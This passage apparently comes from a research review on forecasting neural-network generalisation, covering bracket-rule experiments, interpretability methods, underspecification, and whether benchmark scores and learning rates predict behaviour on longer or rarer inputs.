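The networks had to label strings of brackets as true or false, and two rules fitted every training example. The equal-count rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. Half the training strings, such as `(())`, satisfied both rules, and half, such as `()))`, satisfied neither.

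The rules disagree on `())(()`.

| Bracket | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `(` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening minus closing so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The final 0 means the counts are equal, so the equal-count rule accepts the string. The nesting rule rejects it because of the −1 at the third bracket. Li and colleagues kept all strings of this kind out of the training data and used 1,000 of them as a test. A network scores 100% if it follows the nesting rule and 0% if it follows the equal-count rule. The test strings were no longer than the training strings, which had up to 40 brackets, so the study concerns unusual inputs in general rather than length generalisation.

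The researchers trained 270 networks with one to three layers, two or four heads per layer, three levels of weight decay and 15 combinations of starting weights and data order. All got at least 99% of new ordinary strings right. On the test strings, 66 networks scored 0%, 28 scored at least 90%, and many scored in between. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule. Changing only the starting weights or the data order could shift the test score by more than 90 percentage points. The learning rate was 0.0001 throughout, so the study does not show whether the rate affects the choice of rule.

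Another 18 networks, all with one layer and no weight decay, scored about 55% because they looked only at the first bracket and answered "true" if it was an opening one. They can't have used this rule on ordinary strings, where it would have given the wrong answer for half of the false examples, so their accuracy on those strings didn't reveal it. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks suppress it only on familiar inputs.

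### Heads that track the nesting

Each network gave its answer at an end marker after the last bracket. The researchers measured how much attention each head paid from this marker to every bracket. They call a position a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point, as at the third bracket in the example. A head tracks violations on a string if it pays more attention to every violation than to any other position, or less attention to every violation than to any other position. A hierarchical head does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

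Most hierarchical heads were one of two types. A violation-detecting head always attends more to violations than to other positions. A sign-matching head does so only if the whole string has more closing than opening brackets, and otherwise attends more to the other positions. Among networks with hierarchical heads on ordinary strings, 81% had the sign-matching type, 9% had the violation-detecting type and 8% had both.

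The forecast was that a network would follow the nesting rule, here defined as scoring above 50% on the test, if it had at least one head that was hierarchical on ordinary strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the rule. But only 68% of those that followed the rule had such a head, so its absence was much less informative than its presence.

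The 96% is hard to judge on its own because some settings led to nesting anyway. For example, all the networks with two layers and the strongest weight decay learned it. The researchers therefore compared several predictors on networks not used to fit them. Each score below is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting network, so guessing would give 0.5.

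| Predictor | New networks with familiar settings | New networks with unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For familiar settings, knowing how a network was set up gave a better forecast than looking inside it. Looking inside was more useful only for combinations of depth and weight decay that were absent from the data used to fit the predictor. The 15 attention statistics, such as a head's largest attention weight, made no reference to nesting. They predicted about as well as the heads that the researchers had defined with the two rules in mind, but using them required fitting a predictor to networks with known test results.

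The researchers also studied 79 networks trained to turn English statements into questions, a task where the seed can decide which auxiliary verb a network moves. In 59 of the networks, they found heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary in ordinary sentences. About 76% of these 59 networks followed the correct rule, and of all the networks that followed it, 85% had such a head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks, or 67%, followed the correct rule, so finding such a head raised the probability that a network followed it only from 67% to 76%.

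### Patterns that predict a rule without producing it

To test whether the heads caused the behaviour that their presence predicted, Li and colleagues forced every head in the bracket networks to attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average. On the test strings, networks with violation-detecting heads became less accurate, as we would expect if those heads help to apply the nesting rule. Networks with sign-matching heads became more accurate, so these heads interfered with the nesting rule even though their presence predicted that a network would follow it. Ablating one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

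A possible reason is that every test string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a sign-matching head attends to the positions without violations and away from the evidence for rejecting the string. Attending equally to all positions would return some attention to that evidence. Li and colleagues leave open whether these heads are a by-product of learning the nesting rule or a useful component that malfunctions on unusual strings. In the question task, ablating the heads changed average test accuracy by less than one percentage point.

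A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings favoured violations on the test strings, which contradicts their description. The ablation result therefore depends on which strings are used to classify the heads. The researchers had used the test strings, but when they used ordinary strings instead, ablating either type of head tended to lower test accuracy. Someone who had only ordinary strings could have predicted the rule fairly well, but would probably have been wrong about what sign-matching heads contribute on the test strings.

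The recursion head in the successor networks could be a similar case. Even if removing it had no effect, its strength might still predict which networks will handle long numbers. To find out, researchers could measure its strength in many networks on numbers of up to 17 bits, then compare that with each network's accuracy on longer numbers. The relationship would have to hold among networks trained at the same learning rate. Otherwise the learning rate alone might predict accuracy just as well, as depth and weight decay did for the bracket networks.

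### Choosing training data to favour one rule

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used the same bracket task to work in the opposite direction. They started from the rule they wanted and looked for training data that would make networks learn it. Their method relies on the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights near a solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For very small ε, the coefficient is

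λ = −log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)].

For a single weight w with loss w², the range of weights with loss at most ε has width 2√ε. Halving ε divides the width by √2, so λ is 1/2. For the flatter loss w⁴, the same calculation gives 1/4. A low λ means many settings of the weights work almost equally well.

In Bayesian statistics, if two solutions fit n examples equally well, the odds favour the one with the lower coefficient by a factor of roughly n to the power of the difference between their coefficients. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the odds are about 100 to 1. Ordinary training does not choose weights by this rule, and Wang and Murfet describe the correspondence between Bayesian statistics and training as a hypothesis.

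They estimated how giving more weight to each of 1,024 training strings would change the coefficient, both in networks that followed the nesting rule and in networks that followed the equal-count rule. The strings with the largest differences included two recognisable kinds. "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as `(())))`. "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and closing brackets are ahead for at least as much of the string as opening ones, as in `))()()`.

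Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them to the training data gives no direct information about which rule is right. The researchers replaced some of the false examples with extra strings of one kind or the other and trained 100 new networks on each data set.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the test strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | 0.497 |

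When the data included more almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned the equal-count rule. Including more almost-equal strings moved the average towards nesting, but less decisively. Wang and Murfet attribute the difference to how rare almost-nested strings are. Of 100,000 random strings, about 500 are almost nested and 3,700 are almost equal, so adding almost-nested strings changed the data more.

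The coefficients changed as planned for only one of the data sets. More almost-nested strings raised the coefficient of nesting networks and left that of equal-count networks nearly unchanged. The almost-equal strings were meant to raise the coefficient of equal-count networks, but they lowered the coefficient of all networks, most of all nesting ones. The predicted direction of the result was correct, but the reason for the prediction was wrong.

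A simpler explanation may account for both results. The two counts differ by exactly two in both kinds of string, so counting should be about equally hard. But almost-nested strings may be hard for a network that looks for violations, because they have violations only at their last two positions, while almost-equal strings may be easy because they have many.

Wang and Murfet also tested the method on a language model with 3 million parameters, where they targeted induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Setting the weight of the relevant training tokens to zero almost entirely prevented the heads from forming, and multiplying it by four made them form sooner. The measurements took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

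### What each inspection method can establish

The methods differ in what a positive result means and in how much work it takes.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | Where a head reads from | Whether the answer depends on it | Running the network and interpreting the maps |
| Probe | That the vectors contain a quantity in readable form | Whether the network uses it | Labelled examples |
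| Ablation | That the answer depends on a component | What the component computes | Runs for every component or combination |
| Perturbation | How the answer responds to a specific change | Whether it responds the same way on other inputs | A hypothesis precise enough to predict the response |
| Short program | A whole procedure that gives nearly the same answers | Whether it covers rare cases | Fitting and pruning for each network |

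Probes for parity separated the two groups of permutation networks, but the researchers needed activation patching to confirm that the networks used parity. A negative ablation result is hard to interpret because other components may compensate for the one removed. In the bracket networks, flattening all the attention had little effect on ordinary strings but a large effect on the test strings.

The method that takes the least work can be good enough for forecasting. The bracket study needed only attention maps to make its forecasts, but it needed causal tests to find out what the heads did. Saving work matters more in large models. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes studying attention maps in these models because circuits, the parts of a network that perform a particular task, take a lot of work to identify and often do not carry over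 to other tasks or models.

### Translating a network into a short program

A complete program is the most informative of these results, since anyone can work out what it does on an input of any length. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to extract one automatically. RASP is a family of small programming languages whose operations match the parts of a transformer. One operation chooses which positions to read from, another averages the values there, and a third processes each position separately.

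The method first rewrites the network as a program, with separate variables for the different paths information can take. The translation is exact if the network's normalisation steps can be replaced by linear ones, but it is far too long to read. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a network with one layer and four heads produced a program of 56 lines, and one with four layers and four heads produced 16,201,616 lines. The method then deletes lines that barely affect the answers and tries to replace learned matrices with simple named operations, such as "find the same token". Both programs shrank to the same three steps: count the characters, score each by its count and choose the one with the highest score.

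Another program came from a network that read brackets nested at most four deep and had to list the symbols that could come next. It attends equally to a start marker and all the brackets so far, which gives the share of each symbol. It then applies three tests:

- another opening bracket is possible if opening minus closing brackets is less than four;
- a closing bracket is possible if there are more opening than closing ones;
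- the string can end if the numbers are equal.

After `((((`, for example, the difference is four, so only a closing bracket can follow. The program also shows why the network might fail on very long strings. It uses shares of the total, so a difference of one bracket changes the result by about 5% after 20 symbols but only 0.1% after 1,000. The trained network may not be precise enough to detect such a small change.

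Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on lengths up to 150. They counted a translation as successful if the program gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

| Tasks | Networks that generalised | Successful translations | Networks that did not generalise | Successful translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
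| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The table counts one main network per task. It supports the idea that networks which generalise to longer inputs often run short programs. But translation failed for five networks that did generalise, so a failed translation does not prove that a network will fail on long inputs.

A more serious problem with using the method for forecasts is that the researchers fitted the programs on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so they had already used the network's behaviour on inputs longer than those in training. When they used only the training lengths, they could also translate some networks that did not generalise, but those programs might not match the networks on longer inputs. A program can also pass the 90% threshold and still be wrong on rare cases, such as numbers made up only of 1s in the successor task.

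### Several explanations for one network

Even a perfect match may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1. They checked every circuit in the network, meaning every subset of units and connections that links the inputs to the output, and found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. On average, each of the 85 had about 536 consistent interpretations as a combination of logical operations such as AND and OR, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

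They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each could be running. They accepted a match only if changing the corresponding internal values always had the effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so requiring an algorithm to predict the effects of interventions did not settle the question either.

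These networks are tiny, and the number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logical operations at once. But the number rose with network size, and a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that real language models may differ, but think anyone who relies on that difference should show why the problem would disappear.

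They also discuss the practical reply that several explanations are acceptable if they make useful predictions. The bracket task shows how testing new inputs can help us choose among explanations. The explanations "compares the counts" and "checks the nesting" both fit a network's answers on every ordinary string, but they predict different answers for `())(()`. Running the network on that string gives evidence against one of them. An explanation that correctly predicts several surprising answers also deserves more trust on inputs that nobody has tried.

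This reply doesn't work for XOR, which has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training. All the explanations that fit those four inputs make the same predictions, so we can't use a new input to tell them apart. The running-bit and divide-and-conquer methods for parity also agree with each other on inputs of every length. The choice between such explanations doesn't matter for predicting the network's answers, but it does matter for repairing the network or removing a component, because the explanations disagree about what each part does.

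### Evidence from larger models

The clearest forecasts come from small networks trained on one artificial task, but some evidence also comes from general language models. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether each of a model's answers was correct. In one of their five tasks, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The relevant internal variables are whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one. An unusual input might give the prices in lira instead of dollars, which should not affect the answer.

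Their best method first locates such quantities using ordinary inputs. It then copies their values from the model's run on an unusual input into runs on ordinary inputs. If these runs consistently produce the answer that the model gave to the unusual input, the method predicts that the answer is correct. An answer that depends only on the right quantities should stay the same when everything else changes. On average, the method's ranking score, the same measure as in the bracket study, was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods, which used the model's confidence or ordinary probes.

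This result favours causal features, whereas the bracket study found that a pattern can predict behaviour without causing it. Both findings can hold, because a correlated pattern can be useful even if a causal one is usually more reliable. They also concern different predictions, one about a model's individual answers and the other about which rule a whole network follows. The causal method is demanding because researchers must already know at least part of the mechanism for the task.

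Some components of larger models keep their behaviour on unusual inputs. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) examines heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model, that attend to tokens a fixed distance back. This pattern was generally at least as strong on random tokens as on ordinary text. The heads' attention is therefore predictable, but that isn't enough to predict the model's answers. None of these experiments on larger models used short inputs to predict performance on longer ones.

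## What a benchmark score can and cannot show

Inspecting networks takes a lot of work, so researchers usually choose a learning rate by its score. They train networks at several rates, test them on a benchmark (a set of test inputs with a rule for marking the answers), and keep the rate that does best. The argument against relying on this score for longer or rarer inputs is short:

1. A benchmark covers a limited range of inputs.
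2. Networks that run different algorithms can give the same answers within that range.
3. If they do, choosing a learning rate by the score cannot separate them.
4. So the score alone does not support claims about inputs that are longer than those in the benchmark, or very rare within it.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that a benchmark score can't prove how a network will behave on other inputs. The score would still be good evidence if networks with equal scores almost always behaved alike on those inputs. So the argument's importance depends on how often such networks behave differently, and on whether the learning rate is one of the reasons.

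### The range of a benchmark

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a language-model benchmark as a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges. A score estimates performance only under those conditions. The scoring rule can matter as much as the inputs. For example, when a successor network is given 262,143 and outputs one X0 too few, it gets 18 of the 19 tokens right. Scoring whole answers would give it 0% for this item, while scoring individual tokens would give it 95%.

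Some benchmarks cover every possible input. There are only 3,481 pairs of numbers to add modulo 59, so a researcher can test them all. A researcher can also test every number of up to 17 bits in the successor task, but there are about 550 billion numbers with exactly 40 bits. Any benchmark for a task with no limit on input length leaves out almost all of the possible inputs.

### A failure that random testing misses

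Suppose a network fails on one class of input and gets everything else right. At the tested length, this class makes up 1 in 10,000 inputs. A random test of 1,000 items includes at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or about 10%. In the other 90% of tests, the network scores 100%, just like a network without the fault. If the class makes up half of all longer inputs, the faulty network's accuracy there falls to about 50%, while the other network still gets everything right.

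A class of inputs can quickly become common as inputs get longer. In sorting, with numbers from 1 to 256, about 1 in 10,000 lists of 8 contains four consecutive numbers, but roughly half of all lists of 64 do. A class can also become rarer with length, as numbers made up only of 1s do in the successor task.

A bigger random test is an inefficient solution. The test would need about 30,000 items to have a 95% chance of including the class even once. A million items would include it about 100 times, but the score would still be 99.99%, so someone would have to read the wrong answers and notice what they had in common.

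### Equal scores, different behaviour

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed that networks with nearly equal scores can differ widely on another test, even when trained on ordinary language data. They fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the data order and the starting weights of the final classifier. On the standard test, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Pairs of networks gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average, although two networks with 84% accuracy could in principle agree on as few as 68%.

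The second test used pairs of sentences that share words but differ in meaning. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that only checks for shared words will answer that it does. On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. Guessing would have given 50%, so most of the networks were relying on a misleading pattern, some much more than others.

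D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same problem in many other applications. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. A network with the right rule scores as well as the others, but training does not reliably produce it. In other cases, a network scores better by using the wrong rule. For example, a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so a network that ignored them would have scored worse.

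One of their examples is a forecast of an epidemic, which resembles the problem of longer inputs. Early in an epidemic, the number of infections grows at the rate

β − 1/D,

where β is the number of people that each infected person infects per day and D is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the rate is 0.2. It is also 0.2 if β is 1.2 and D is 1. Both models fit the early data equally well, but in the first about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 1.5%. More data from the first few days would not help to choose between them.

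D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary photographs, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7%, and the standard deviation was about 20 times as large, at 2.4 points. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation was only about twice as large as on a comparable set of ordinary photographs. Networks with nearly equal benchmark scores can therefore differ a little or a lot in accuracy on new inputs, depending on the kind of input.

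They list learning-rate schedules among the choices that people make for convenience but that can determine how a network behaves in use. However, their image experiments varied seeds and starting weights, so those results support the claim about the learning rate only by analogy.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work on McCoy and colleagues' networks, which found that those that did well on shared-word sentences and those that did badly lie in separate low-loss regions. This is good evidence that the two groups learned distinct solutions rather than small variations on one, but it does not show which algorithms they learned.

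### Choosing a learning rate by its score

If two learning rates produce networks with the same score, the score gives no reason to prefer either rate. Usually one network scores slightly higher, and the question is whether the difference means anything.

A difference in benchmark scores between two training runs may be mostly noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. For the smaller model, error rates on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points. But the estimated standard deviation of the networks' true error rates, which an unlimited test set would reveal, was 0.21 points. Real differences between the networks therefore accounted for about 7% of the variance (0.21²/0.80²). The runs in the top 15% on one test set were only 0.09 points better than average on another.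 For the larger model, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variation was real.

Even a real difference between two networks' benchmark scores may not predict which will do better on other kinds of input. Across D'Amour and colleagues' 50 classifiers, the correlation between accuracy on ordinary photographs and accuracy on objects in unusual settings was 0.22, with a confidence interval that included zero. For a larger model, the correlation was 0.47. A benchmark score can therefore help predict performance on unfamiliar inputs, but often not well enough to choose between networks with nearly equal scores.

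*MobileLLM-R1* (2025) provides more direct evidence about learning rates, from language models with fewer than a billion parameters. Models with higher learning rates in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, were more accurate after a further stage, but their accuracy at the end of pretraining did not predict this advantage. Someone choosing a rate by the earlier score could easily have missed the best one. However, the result shows only how well the models learned from more training, not how they would handle longer inputs.

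### Evidence that the learning rate changes little

The best evidence against the argument comes from language-model pretraining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, who are not the group behind the successor study, trained models on web text with six optimisers. These included Adam and Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a unit instead of rescaling every weight separately. The researchers divided about 21 million tokens of new web text into 20,480 batches and measured each model's loss on every batch. For any two optimisers A and B, they found

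loss of A on a batch − loss of B on the same batch ≈ C,

where C was nearly the same for all batches. For example, if a model trained with Adam has losses of 3.00, 3.50 and 4.20 on three batches, the model trained with Muon might have 2.95, 3.45 and 4.15. The paper gives the actual gap between these two optimisers after 10,000 updates as 0.07 in the text and 0.04 in a table, but the argument does not depend on its size.

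The constant gap also emerged at every learning rate tested. The researchers trained models at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25 times each optimiser's best rate and compared them with a model trained with Adam at its best rate. The learning rate did affect how early in training the gap emerged. The constant gap also emerged in models with different starting weights, and between Adam and Muon in models with up to 4.5 billion parameters. Training one of the models on research papers or computer code instead of web text prevented the constant gap.

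If this pattern held for all inputs, the argument would be much weaker for language models. A learning rate with a lower average loss would be better by the same amount on every input, so it would be safe to choose a learning rate by its score.

But the measure of agreement also averages over the test text, so it could miss rare failures too. It equals 1 if the gap is exactly constant, and the researchers counted values above 0.95 as approximate agreement. Suppose the losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of 3, and two models agree exactly except on 1 token in 10,000, where one model's loss is higher by 5. That model gives the right token about 150 times less probability, yet the measure would still be about 0.9999. The researchers repeated the comparison on single tokens and reached the same conclusion, but the measure could still miss rare failures.

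Part of the pattern may arise because some text is harder for any competent model to predict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues reject this explanation because they could reduce the loss on any single token almost to zero by training a model on that token alone. Their argument is not convincing, because a model can also memorise the result of one coin toss even though coin tosses are unpredictable.

The study also tested its models on text from other sources. Agreement between optimisers stayed high on another collection of web text. It was lower on research papers and code, though it generally rose during training, and it did not emerge on random tokens. These tests varied the optimiser and the architecture, while the tests of different learning rates used text from the training source. The models were trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the tests did not vary the length of the text. The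 study therefore tests some out-of-distribution behaviour, but not the effect of the learning rate on longer inputs.

*Nexus* (2026) shows that the gap is not constant for every training method. It compares a new method with AdamW on models with 3 billion parameters, using the same learning-rate schedule. The new method's pretraining loss was slightly higher than AdamW's (1.528 versus 1.526), but its loss on other benchmarks was 0.03 lower. If the gap were constant, its loss on those benchmarks would have been slightly higher too.

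### Similar losses with different weights

Two models can have similar losses but different weights. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared small language models trained with AdamW and Muon. Among other things, they measured stable rank, which is low if a weight matrix acts mainly along a few directions. In one comparison, the stable rank was 61 for AdamW and 140 for Muon, although the losses were 3.51 and 3.48. They also found a path between the two sets of weights on which the loss was at most 3.55 at every point they reported.

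They proved that a sharper separation is possible in a much smaller network with two hidden units. With weight decay, AdamW limits the largest single weight, while Muon limits how much a weight matrix can stretch any vector. They constructed a data set for which the solutions within these two limits all fit the training data perfectly but lie in separate regions, and any path between the regions passes through a loss of at least 0.5. Solutions in the two regions divide the training examples between the hidden units differently, so they can give different outputs on new inputs. In sufficiently wide networks, a path with zero loss always exists, although the two optimisers may still allow different solutions.

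Zhang, Kim and colleagues also tested the language models along the path on text from a different source. The intermediate models had lower losses than a weighted average of the two endpoints' losses, but a model can beat that average and still be worse than one of the endpoints. If the endpoints have losses of 5.0 and 4.0, a halfway model with a loss of 4.4 beats their average of 4.5 but is worse than the second endpoint. The result also does not show whether AdamW or Muon leads to models that generalise better. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser and did not study its effect.

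The two studies are compatible, because models with different weights can have similar strengths and weaknesses on ordinary text. For language models, the evidence now suggests that moderate changes in learning rate have little effect on which ordinary text a model predicts poorly. It is still unclear whether this also holds for rare or longer inputs, where the small networks differed.

### Better tests

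D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test, all of which would suit the successor task. A stratified test reports accuracy separately for each group of inputs, such as each recursion depth. A shifted test uses inputs from a different distribution, such as longer numbers. A contrastive test compares inputs that differ in one respect, such as 1011111 and 1111111. Adding 1 to the first number produces a carry that stops at the 0, while in the second the carry passes through every digit.

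When researchers test a model on longer inputs, they should reserve some lengths for the final test and not use them to make any choices about the model. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, with a task in which a transformer copies its input. They trained the weights on lengths 2 to 10, adjusted the architecture using lengths up to 15, and tested the result on lengths 16 to 20. If they had adjusted the architecture on the test lengths, a good score there would have been weaker evidence about other lengths. Choosing a learning rate on the test lengths would weaken the evidence in the same way.

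Their results also show why testing at one longer length is not enough. A standard transformer failed completely on lengths outside its training range, even though the researchers had tuned its learning rate to the highest stable value. A version with position information that favours nearby tokens had some success on slightly longer sequences, but much less on the longest ones. Testing only at length 12 would have overstated how well this version handles longer inputs.

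Reporting results for several seeds and learning rates shows how reliably a training method produces good networks, but only if the tests include difficult inputs. On the standard test alone, McCoy and colleagues' 100 networks would have looked very reliable. Comparing seeds also doesn't reveal a failure that every network shares. For example, "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers", and no network got more than 4% of such pairs right. For fine-tuning, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) helpfully plots the training loss against performance on each out-of-distribution task separately.

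| Remedy | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Several lengths | The length at which accuracy starts to fall | Failures at greater lengths, or on inputs that stay rare |
| Targeted rare cases | Failure on a class that someone has thought of | Classes that nobody has thought of |
| Several seeds and learning rates | How often a training method produces a faulty network | Failures on inputs that the tests leave out |
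| Inspection | Why a network fails, and new classes to test | Parts of the computation that the explanation leaves out |

### When to test and when to inspect

Testing networks on more inputs usually takes less work than inspecting them if a program can generate the inputs and check the answers. Suppose researchers train networks at five learning rates with 25 seeds each, and test every network on 1,000 inputs at each of four lengths. That makes 500,000 test inputs. Each of Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks processed far more than that in training. Inspecting all 125 networks closely would take far more of the researchers' time than running these tests.

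Targeted tests need even fewer examples. If a network always fails on a class that makes up 1 in 10,000 inputs, a single example from that class is enough to reveal the fault. If it fails on half the inputs in that class, the chance that ten examples all miss the fault is 1 in 1,024. Testing takes more work if people have to check the answers, as they might for questions about a long document, but inspecting a large model may not be easy either.

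If the task has a known maximum length and the researchers only need to know whether one network is accurate enough, testing may be sufficient. They should test the network they intend to use, because good results from networks trained with other seeds do not guarantee that this one works.

Testing cannot establish that a network works on inputs of every length, because the network may fail just beyond the longest one tested. That claim needs a proof, or at least an inspection of the network that explains why its computation should keep working. Researchers also can't design tests for a class of inputs that nobody has thought of, and a wrong answer alone rarely shows which part of a network to repair.

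The results of inspecting a network still need to be confirmed by testing. In the bracket task, a pattern of attention predicted which rule a network would follow but did not always help to produce the right answer. Inspection can also help in choosing what to test. In the successor task, the reconstructed algorithm gives a reason to test numbers made up only of 1s, and testing all of them from 18 to 41 bits takes only 24 inputs.
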